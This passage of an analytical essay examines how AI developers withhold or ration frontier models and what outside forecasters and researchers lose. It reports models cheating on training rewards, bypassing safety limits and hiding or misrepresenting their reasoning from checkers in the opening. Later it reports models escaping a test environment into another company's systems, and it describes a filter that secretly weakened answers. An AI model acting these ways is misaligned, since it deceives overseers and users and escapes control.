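The sources described two technical problems. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing its safety limits. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models have begun to hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it.

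Some staff think researchers can fix the problems, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is for the companies to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Outsiders would still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. This is close to the plan Big Technology described, but the motive is safety instead of profit.

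Neither company announced such a policy. An OpenAI spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but both companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. The story shows that a serious debate exists, but not how many staff are on each side or what executives think. No one in it argues that the companies should keep models in-house to save compute. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. In other words, they expected commercial pressure to push models out of the company, whereas if the compute argument is right, that pressure will eventually keep them in.

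### How a safety restriction can favour in-house research

A developer that withholds a model to protect the public can end up with exclusive use of a better research tool, even if that wasn't its aim. If the danger is that an outsider might use the model to break into a bank, the developer has to keep it from outsiders but can still give it to its own staff, whom it can vet and monitor.

Anthropic cleared Mythos for its own staff after a 24-hour review and put a model of the same class on general sale 15 weeks later. In the spring, when its partners could use Mythos only for cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that its staff used it "heavily" for coding and data generation. Staff didn't have to wait for the safeguards against misuse that the public version needed.

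The size of the advantage depends on how much faster research goes with the new model than with the best one on sale. If it went 20% faster, the developer's researchers would do 18 weeks' work in 15, a gain of three weeks. If it went twice as fast, they would gain 15 weeks. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had not enabled it to make two years of progress in one, and in August, with less confidence, that Model 2 hadn't either. So by its own assessment, the gain was well short of 15 weeks.

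Outside groups can't close this kind of gap by spending more. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. That many tokens would have cost about $1,250 at the list price of the best models on sale in November. Many nonprofits could afford that for an important question, but they would be buying a weaker model's output.

A developer that holds back a strong model gains less of an advantage over rival developers than over people who can't train a model themselves, because rivals have unreleased models of their own and catch up quickly. In April the head of Anthropic's security testing team expected other companies to match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol 80 days after Anthropic opened Mythos to partners, and reported that it came close to Mythos on one hacking benchmark with about a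 third as much output.

If the danger comes from a model's own behaviour, such as deceiving its users or escaping from its test environment, the model is dangerous inside the company too, perhaps more so, because it has access to the developer's systems. During testing in July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If a model fails the first review, the developer doesn't get a better research tool either.

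A developer can often reduce this danger enough for its own staff to use the model before it can do so for millions of customers. It can cut off the model's internet access, record everything it does and stop it within seconds. Outside users might accept the same conditions, but the developer would have to trust them to comply.

### Evidence of a compute motive

Developers choose which reasons to publish, and safety is a more flattering reason than a lack of chips. But they have admitted to shortages before, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023 and for the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. Their silence about compute in the other cases is therefore weak evidence that a shortage wasn't the main reason.

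The known cases are also a biased sample. They came to light because a developer disclosed them, a government intervened or somebody made a mistake. Model 2 became publicly known only because Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and OpenAI's mathematics model only because OpenAI wanted to publish the model's proofs. A developer keeping a model in-house to save chips would have little reason to announce it, so there may well be other cases.

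Still, developers weren't generally closing access in 2026. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it found to be at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5. By late November anyone could buy Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra for $40 per million output tokens. Customers who had no access to a Mythos-class model in April could thus buy a later one for about a third of the $125 that Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview.

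The delays weren't unusually long, either. OpenAI had GPT-4 for at least six months before releasing it, while Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available 15 weeks after it first used Mythos internally. But models improved faster in 2026 than in 2022, so a shorter delay could leave outside users just as far behind.

| Model | First internal use | Outside access in 2026 | Stated reason for the limit | Compute or cost given as a reason |
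|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | A few testers by March 26, over 40 organisations from April 7 | Hacking ability | Only in a leaked draft, which mentioned the running cost |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No public date | Fable 5 on general sale June 9–12 and from July 1; Mythos 5 for selected partners | US export controls; for Mythos 5, also hacking ability | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No public date | About 20 partners from June 26, general release July 9 | Government request | Only for a high-speed version |
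| Model 2 | Probably by July 15 | None as of August | Exploratory model | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | No public date | General release by autumn, after a delay in August | Hacking ability and misalignment | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public date | None | Failed alignment standards | No |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Before October 6 | None, but OpenAI published its results | None given | No |

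## Limits on models that customers can still use

Developers also ration the models they already sell, through price, speed, usage caps or bans on certain kinds of work. They may also reserve larger models for customers who pay extra. Anthropic's free plan, for example, includes only two of its smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku. At busy times, subscribers who pay $100 or more a month get priority over people on the free and $20 plans. Customers pay double the usual price per token for Fable 5.2 to answer up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

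### Usage caps

Caps matter most for subscriptions, because a subscriber pays the same for light and heavy use. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly caps, in addition to limits that reset every five hours. In an email reproduced in *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs* (tankenmate, 2025), it blamed account sharing, resale of access and people who ran Claude around the clock. Anthropic expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Willison (2025) quotes its example of a user who got "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of use from a $200 plan. Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, had a separate weekly cap, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*.

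Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* doubled the five-hour usage limits for two weeks that month, except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. The timing suggests that the company had spare chips at night and at weekends, though it may just have wanted to attract customers. If its researchers could have used those chips at short notice, it would have had less reason to give customers the extra usage.

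In early April Anthropic stopped covering third-party agent tools, such as the open-source OpenClaw, under Claude subscriptions. The Decoder reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason. Subscribers could still connect these tools to Claude if they paid by use, but The Next Web (2026) reported that this would cost some of them up to 50 times as much. Anthropic was therefore still willing to supply the compute, but not for a flat fee. It may also have had a competitive motive, since OpenClaw's creator had joined OpenAI in February and the change favoured Anthropic's own Claude Code.

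Anthropic relaxed its limits when it got more chips. On May 6 it announced that it would take over SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, ended a reduction at peak hours and raised the API limits for its Opus models. A week later it temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. Subscribers were still unhappy with the limits on Claude Max, its $100 and $200 plans, and this led to a lawsuit, which Bonifacic (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits*.

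The temporary increase lasted four months. On September 14 Anthropic replaced it with a permanent increase of 25% over the old limits. paddo (2026) calculates in *The Raise That Is a Cut* that subscribers went from 150% to 125% of the old limits, a cut of 17%. Their limits were still higher than in April. At the end of October Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers on the $200 plan but kept their weekly limit the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

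### Fable on subscription plans

Anthropic was most open about a shortage when it launched Fable 5 on June 9. It expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", so it gave subscribers the model at no extra cost for only two weeks. From June 23, subscribers would have to pay by use until Anthropic had enough capacity to put Fable back into their plans. The deadline did not apply to customers who already paid by use.

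The US export order interrupted this plan. When Fable returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly limit on it until July 19. Anthropic then made that arrangement permanent for its $100 and $200 plans. People on the $20 plan got a one-time credit of $100 and have since paid for Fable based on usage. These terms still applied in December, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

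Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to serve its subscribers. If it did, competition would have moved chips from research to customers, the opposite of what the compute argument predicts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, Anthropic said only that it was investing in more capacity.

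### Whether the chips went to research

In its notices about caps, Anthropic mentions the needs of other customers but not those of its researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic raises Claude Code and Opus API rate limits* reported that the company also said the SpaceX chips would directly improve the service for subscribers. The limits tightened when demand surged and loosened when chips arrived, as would be expected if Anthropic were struggling to keep up with customer demand.

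Research still contributed to the shortage. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent more than two-thirds of its compute budget on research, so the shortage it reported was in the capacity left for customers. Moving a tenth of its research compute to customers would have increased their supply by at least a fifth, which might have made some of the caps unnecessary. Anthropic chose to keep that compute on research and limit subscribers' use. This is a milder form of what the compute argument predicts, because the total compute serving customers was still growing quickly.

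### Products that OpenAI closed

OpenAI closed a product partly to free compute. On March 24, 2026, it announced that it was shutting down Sora, its video generator, including the API. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows" and that the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that all the frontier developers were short of computing power for both research and commercial work.

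OpenAI seems to have wanted Sora's chips for both research and serving customers. In a statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026), it said that focusing its compute would help it "innovate faster" and serve "enterprises and developers" more efficiently. Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, or $365 million a year. Even if all of that was compute, it was about 0.7% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

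OpenAI is also ending a service that outside researchers use more: fine-tuning, which lets customers train a developer's model further on their own data. According to *Models are plateauing, Capabilities are becoming a commodity* (Toppin, 2026), OpenAI announced in May that it would wind down self-serve fine-tuning, and will stop accepting training jobs on January 6, 2027. Its reasoning models also no longer show customers the probability they assign to each possible next token, which people had used to judge a model's confidence. Ending fine-tuning should free some chips. Toppin suggests other motives for such changes, including financial pressure on developers and the hope that customers will find it harder to switch to a competitor.

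### The limits on using Fable for AI research

Anthropic placed a different kind of limit on Fable 5 by restricting the work customers could do with it. It described filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation in its launch announcement, but disclosed another restriction only in the model's 319-page system card. If someone asked for help with "frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model), Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them.

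Anthropic's examples of restricted work were building the systems used for a model's main training run, spreading training over many machines and designing AI chips. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods Anthropic planned to use, which were altering the customer's prompt, using steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

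Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It wrote that recent models could speed up their own development, and it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. Weakening the answers would also stop people willing to ignore those terms.

In the Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and had recently left the research institute AI2, objected most strongly to the secrecy. He argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned. Anthropic told users when its other filters intervened, and Lambert asked why it hadn't done the same for AI research. He concluded that this measure looked more like an attempt to protect Anthropic's market position. He also said Fable couldn't be trusted for work on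 building models.

Andrew Ng, who used to lead Google's Brain research team, objected to the restriction even after Anthropic had made it visible. He compared it to Microsoft banning people from using its tools to write competing software. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, including the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He also thought such sudden rule changes would make businesses wary of relying on any one developer.

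Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, as complaining that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Howard thought the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for hacking and biology. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that a robust visible filter takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said a hidden filter could be narrower and had let it launch sooner. Lambert welcomed the change but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

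Anthropic still filters some requests related to frontier LLM development. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still lists a "narrow set" of these tasks, and the help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 mentions filters for the same purpose. Customers pay for requests that these filters block before Fable has written anything, but not for requests blocked at that point for cybersecurity. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false alarms are rarer for LLM development. Axios reported that Anthropic loosened its other filters in September, promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and up to about 60% fewer on cybersecurity.

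Frontier model development is difficult to separate from other research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, argues that much technical safety research falls near the boundary, and that a filter will make mistakes even where the boundary is clear. But most AI research is still allowed. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning experiments in which the model makes a change, measures the result and tries again. The restriction mainly affects people who build the systems for training very large models.

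Anthropic's restriction limits the ability to do research, but it saves almost no compute. Under the original version, Fable still answered the question, so each weakened answer probably used about as much compute as a normal one. Passing the request to Opus may use less compute, but the total saving is small if the restriction affects only 0.03% of traffic.

This gives a developer a way to protect its lead while still selling its model for other uses. Whitfill had doubted that a lead in AI-driven research would last, because competitors could buy the leader's best model. That concern weakens if the leader can stop them from using it to build the next one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable to speed up their own work. Competitors can still use other models, though, and Understanding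 AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model.

### Prices of the strongest models

The list prices of the strongest models have both fallen and risen. Claude Opus 4 cost three times as much as the later versions of Opus that replaced it, according to *AI API Pricing June 2026* (2026). Fable 5 cost more than those later versions but less than Opus 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model of that name at the same price Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

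| Model | On sale by | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | August 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (March 2026) suggested that AI might never be so cheap again, because developers would have to show profits before selling shares. Anthropic sold its shares in November, and by the end of that month it was charging 20% less for Fable than in June.

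The cost of a task can change even if the price per token doesn't. Toppin notes that Opus 4.7 splits text into about 35% more tokens, so the same text costs about 35% more at the same price per token. The cost can also fall if a model needs fewer tokens to finish a task, as OpenAI says of GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether ordinary users are being priced out

In November 2025 the AI researcher Daniel Paleka argued that ordinary users would be priced out of the best AI tools. This has roughly happened to people who pay $20 a month. They have to pay extra for Fable, and $20 buys only 500,000 output tokens from Fable 5.2, not counting the cost of input. OpenAI includes GPT-6 Astra in its $100 and $200 plans, with a cap on messages, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

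But cheaper models catch up quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale a month after Fable 5 first did, and The Decoder said it performed similarly to Fable 5 at a third of the cost. In September OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's rate card lists the new model at $10 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Sol is at least as capable as its predecessor, the price of Fable 5-level ability fell by four-fifths in 15 weeks.

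Subscribers on the $20 plan have benefited too, because their plan includes Opus. In the results that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 beat September's Fable 5.1 on 10 of the 11 tests with scores for the public versions of both models, and the result on the other test was mixed. These subscribers were therefore about three months behind on most tasks. They may be further behind on long, difficult ones, since Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, while Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

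Paleka's argument holds up better for the total bill than for the price of a token, because agents use so many tokens. Quartz reported that Uber spent its annual budget for AI agents in three months and then limited each developer to $1,500 a month. SemiAnalysis estimates that Meta was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, compared with $2,400 a year for a $200-a-month subscription.

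### What a heavy user can run

Sam Altman said in June 2026 that OpenAI's heaviest internal user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That averages about 39,000 tokens a second, so the user must be running many agents at once. OpenAI's lowest listed rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 40 cents per million tokens, which applies to tokens it has recently processed and stored. At that rate, an outside customer would pay $40,000 a month for the same amount of use. If all the tokens were output, the customer would pay $2 million.

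A top-tier subscriber's maximum use is harder to estimate, because Anthropic states its limits as multiples of the $20 plan rather than in tokens. The Next Web reported cost increases of up to 50 times, which give a rough idea. If someone on a $200 plan faced a 50-fold increase, they had been getting $10,000 of use a month at API prices, a quarter of the lowest figure for OpenAI's employee.

Altman also said that someone outside OpenAI had used more than its heaviest internal user. OpenAI was therefore willing to sell at least one customer as much as any of its employees used. Most outside users are limited by money, which limits employees less. When Anthropic's in-house use of Claude overtook its spending on staff in April, the average employee was using more than their salary could have bought at list prices.

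## What forecasters, nonprofits and academics lose

When a developer restricts a model, outside users usually keep working with an older or weaker model than the developer's staff have. Their loss depends on how much more the restricted model would have helped with their kind of work.

### From a delay to a difference in output

Cleo Nardo's forum post *Model access for third-parties* uses a simple ratio to turn a delay into a difference in output. Let uplift(T) be the uplift from the best in-house model at time T. If outside users get every model after the same lag, at time T they are working with the best model from T − lag. The access gap is then:

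gap = uplift(T) ÷ uplift(T − lag)

A gap of 2 means that someone at the developer gets through twice as much work as an equally good person outside.

The size of the gap depends on how many times uplift doubles during the lag. If uplift doubles every six months, a six-month lag always produces a twofold gap, and a three-month lag a gap of about 1.4 times, however advanced AI has become. But if each doubling comes sooner than the last, a six-month lag spans more and more doublings, so the gap grows even if the lag stays the same.

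Nardo expects public models to be three to six months behind the best in-house ones. The post takes its uplift figures from the AI Futures model, the *AI 2027* group's projection of how AI will speed up its own development. Dividing these figures gives the gaps below.

| Date | In-house uplift | Uplift three months behind | Gap | Uplift six months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
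| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

All these figures lie on one curve. For example, if outside users are three months behind a developer's staff, they get the uplift of 84 that the staff have in February 2029 in May. Uplift almost doubles in the six months before June 2028, but it doubles more than seven times in the six months before May 2029, when AI becomes superintelligent in the projection.

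Suppose a nonprofit has ten researchers in February 2029, and the AI they can use is six months behind the developer's. They would do as much work as 33 people working without AI, while ten researchers at the developer would do as much as 840. The nonprofit would need about 255 researchers to match that output. Nardo therefore thinks that closing the access gap might help outside groups more than a tenfold increase in their staff.

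These projections are for software research and development, and the biggest gaps are in the part of the curve furthest from any data. Nardo put question marks beside the outside users' figures for June 2028. Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap for outside users, because AI speeds up most of their work less than it speeds up software.

The overstatement could be large. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of a policy analyst's work as much as it speeds up software, but doesn't help with the other 10%, such as waiting for a ministry to release data. If u is the software uplift, the analyst's own uplift is:

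1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/u)

This can never exceed 10. With a six-month lag, the analyst's gap would be 1.7 in June 2028, 3.4 in February 2029 and 2.0 in May 2029, compared with 1.9, 25 and 189 for software. The analyst's gap shrinks by May 2029 because even the older model then does its 90% of the work quickly, and the analyst spends most of their time on the other 10%. If AI helped with only half of the work, the gap would be at most about 1.3 on any of the three dates.

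A simpler limit, which doesn't depend on any projection, is that the gap can't be bigger than the in-house uplift as long as an old model is no worse than none. If the newest model makes a task go 30% faster than it would without AI, an outside user who can't have that model produces at most 23% less than they would with it.

The loss also depends on whether the work can wait. If access lagged by three months, an institute writing a report on flood insurance would finish at most three months later, because it could wait for the model and then work as fast as the developer's staff could have. But in May 2029, an institute that has to keep up with those staff, perhaps to judge whether what they are building is safe, would face new work arriving 20 times as fast as an outside group of the same size could produce it. Forecasters can't wait either, since a forecast is useless once the event has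 happened.

### Five sources of an access gap

Nardo lists five sources of an access gap, starting with the one likely to be most severe:

1. The developer never releases its best model, or supplies it only to partners such as the military or chipmakers.
2. The developer releases the model, but its staff have it first.
3. The public version refuses requests that the in-house version accepts.
4. Outside users can't afford to run the model as much as staff do, or usage limits stop them.
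5. Staff can train the model further for their own tasks, and outside users can't.

Nardo put the chance of the first of these, non-release, at perhaps 10% for the generation after Mythos. Nardo thinks deployment lags did little harm before Mythos because each model was so similar to the last that using the older one for a few weeks hardly mattered. Nardo expects the lags to grow as models need more vetting and governments take a bigger part in release decisions, although developers' need for revenue encourages them to release sooner. The US government's interventions of June 2026 left most customers without Fable 5 for 19 days and without GPT-5.6 Sol for 13. Those delays are short compared with the three to six months in the table, but they added to the time taken by the developers' own testing.

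A shortage of compute could cause either of the first two, but it affects cost most directly. Nardo expects prices to rise partly because developers will have more valuable uses for the same chips. Nardo still ranks cost only fourth, because philanthropists could give outside groups billions of dollars to spend on AI. Donors could also invest in compute, so that their funds grow as AI gets more expensive. This reasoning assumes that developers would sell their best models without a markup, and the money would mainly help groups whose work these donors want to fund. A university department studying local government probably couldn't count on this money.

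Nardo doesn't expect the lack of further training to matter much, because a model that developers have trained well for their own tasks should also do well on similar ones. Policy and conceptual research may be too different from those tasks to benefit. Nardo doubts that giving outside users the same training tools would solve this problem, and suggests that those users build tests of the work they care about for developers to train on.

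### Using a model and studying it

One commenter on the post distinguished using a model for work from studying the model itself, and thought access for each was about equally important. Someone who wants help with a report needs the most capable model they can afford, while a researcher studying models may need to train one further, inspect its internal activity or write the opening of its answer to see how it continues. Outside users could lose one kind of access and keep the other. For example, OpenAI will stop accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, but customers will still be able to use its models for their own work.

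Groups that test models before release can examine models that nobody else outside the developers can reach, but as far as Nardo knows, they can't use the best in-house models to speed up their own research. A tester could therefore examine a new model months before the public gets it, but have to write the report on it using an older one.

Open-weight models are the easiest to study, since anyone can inspect and retrain them. But they don't replace access to a closed model for people who want to know how that particular model behaves.

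### How much forecasts improve with newer models

Researchers have measured how fast forecasting improves with each new model more carefully than anyone has measured the same for policy analysis. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which collects probability forecasts from AI systems and people and scores them once the outcomes are known. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The institute adjusts the scores for how hard the questions were.

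In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (lower scores are better). It also notes that the median member of the public had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, with a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 a year later. The score fell from 0.117 to 0.102, still 0.017 behind the superforecasters, or about another year of progress at that rate.

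The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with a frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its own estimate gets less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

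Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by having people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten of its professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is too close to zero to say which team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

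Within about a year, the best AI tool available to forecasters went from clearly worse than a professional team to roughly as good. An organisation still using the bots of mid-2025 would miss most of that improvement, though some of it came from people building better bots around the models.

### What a short lag costs a forecaster

A lag of a few months harms forecasts much less. The public had to wait 15 weeks for a model of the same class as the one Anthropic's staff were using in February 2026. At the pace Bastani and colleagues measured, 15 weeks of progress lowers the Brier score by about 0.004. A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.1% to each event that then happened would score 0.102. Someone 15 weeks behind would have given 67.4%, and someone a year behind 65.8%. Even if forecasting improved twice as fast in 2026, the 15-week lag would lower the probability by about one and a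 half percentage points.

Metaculus compared models more directly in spring 2026. It ran 65 of its own bots with the same prompt and scored them against each other, with higher scores for better forecasters.

| Model | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
| o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |

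OpenAI released o3 about eight months before GPT-5.2, but the two models scored almost the same, and GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5.2. The ranges are wide enough to hide a real difference of several points in either direction, but a forecaster whose model was one generation behind wouldn't have noticed that difference in about 300 questions.

The tools around the model now seem to matter more. Metaculus's own bots, which give a model news summaries and a standard prompt, came first in one tournament in early 2025 and second in the next. In spring 2026 none of them made the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If so, a nonprofit with good forecasting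 tools and a six-month-old model should do about as well as someone who asks the newest model directly. A developer's staff could build good tools too, if they cared enough about forecasting.

ForecastBench has one comparison of this kind. The xAI team entered its preview of Grok 4.20 before the model's full release, gave it standard search and programming tools, and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, an outside company, used two of OpenAI's public models, o3 and GPT-5, in a more elaborate system. The two entries tied for second place, behind the superforecasters. But Cassi had some help from other people's forecasts, because its system reconsidered any forecast that disagreed strongly with a prediction market. Without this step, its score would have been worse by nearly 0.01, which is about eight months of progress at the measured pace.

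Market prices may be the best forecasts available for the questions they cover. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters are shown the current price. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including AI systems and human groups, 442 did worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Someone who can look up a good price therefore loses little by having an old model. But few markets cover questions such as how a change in housing benefit would affect rents in one city, so an analyst has to rely on the model for those.

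Alexander also points to a lack of evidence on how well AI makes conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Policy analysts constantly need these forecasts to compare the likely effects of different government decisions. Newer models might be much better at conditional forecasting, or no better.

An access gap could hurt analysts more than forecasters. A policy report takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest, so writing one is more like completing a freelance project than estimating a single probability. Opus 5.5 scored about half as much as Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, so someone limited to Opus, the cheaper model, would have finished about half as many such projects. The index doesn't measure policy work directly, and many freelance projects involve design or programming, but the result is a reason not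 to judge the loss from forecasting scores alone.

### Users who depend on a developer indirectly

Some outsiders use developers' models only through other companies. In its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes forecasts from three AI forecasting companies alongside those of experts. Companies like these often build on developers' models. Cassi's 2025 system needed OpenAI's models, and Torchcast, whose systems led ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July, combines its own models with commercial ones.

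If developers stopped selling access to new models, the forecasting companies would fall behind, and so would everyone who relied on them. The companies could train open-weight models for forecasting, but a political scientist reading their results might not know that anything had changed.

Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters, the alternative to AI, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. Large organisations can pay that for a few important decisions, but a small nonprofit that now asks an AI system dozens of questions a month would probably have to stop asking most of them.

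### Researchers blocked by safeguards

Nardo guessed that safeguards wouldn't contribute much to the access gap, having seen no outside safety researchers complain about them. Several did so in the comments, including one at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. In about five days of using Fable, this researcher's requests were blocked "reasonably often", even though they only involved reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. The researcher was sure the work had nothing to do with hacking or AI development, and thought the biology filter explained only some of the blocks.

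Others tried to find the cause. Two people lost access to Fable mid-conversation when they asked about a Forethought paper that compares the human brain with a trained AI model. Fable explained the same paper to another commenter, and the filter triggered only when the answer reached a kind of artificial neural network modelled on brain cells. The same topic did not trigger it through the API. This suggests that the biology filter was reacting to words about brains, but nobody outside Anthropic could check.

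Blocked researchers still get an answer from Opus, so not knowing how Fable will handle their requests can hurt their work more than the block does. One commenter, who was building unusual model designs, stopped using Fable for that work after a few refusals, partly out of fear that it would secretly weaken the answers it did give. Anthropic had by then promised to make that restriction visible. Someone else avoided any blocks across about two million tokens of similar research on Fable by starting new conversations and wording requests carefully.

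Biologists have lost more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because perfecting a narrower filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic loosened the filter in August, but this mostly helped students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

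Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, saw this as a sign of where access was heading. Goldman quotes him arguing that concentrating such abilities in one company slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity overall.

Some researchers can apply to use models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic now has a verification programme for life scientists, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have one for cybersecurity. In July a commenter said they knew of no equivalent for people whose work touches on AI development. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had no version of Fable without those restrictions.

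Forecasters and policy analysts don't fit well into any of these programmes. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, singles out three groups: governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders. Each can argue that it needs a strong model to protect the public from the model. A group that wants to forecast election results or compare pension reforms can't argue that. Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners for the importance of their software, so even perfect security wouldn't have got a small research institute onto the list, though Nardo had expected outside groups' access to depend on good security.

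### Evaluators who depend on goodwill

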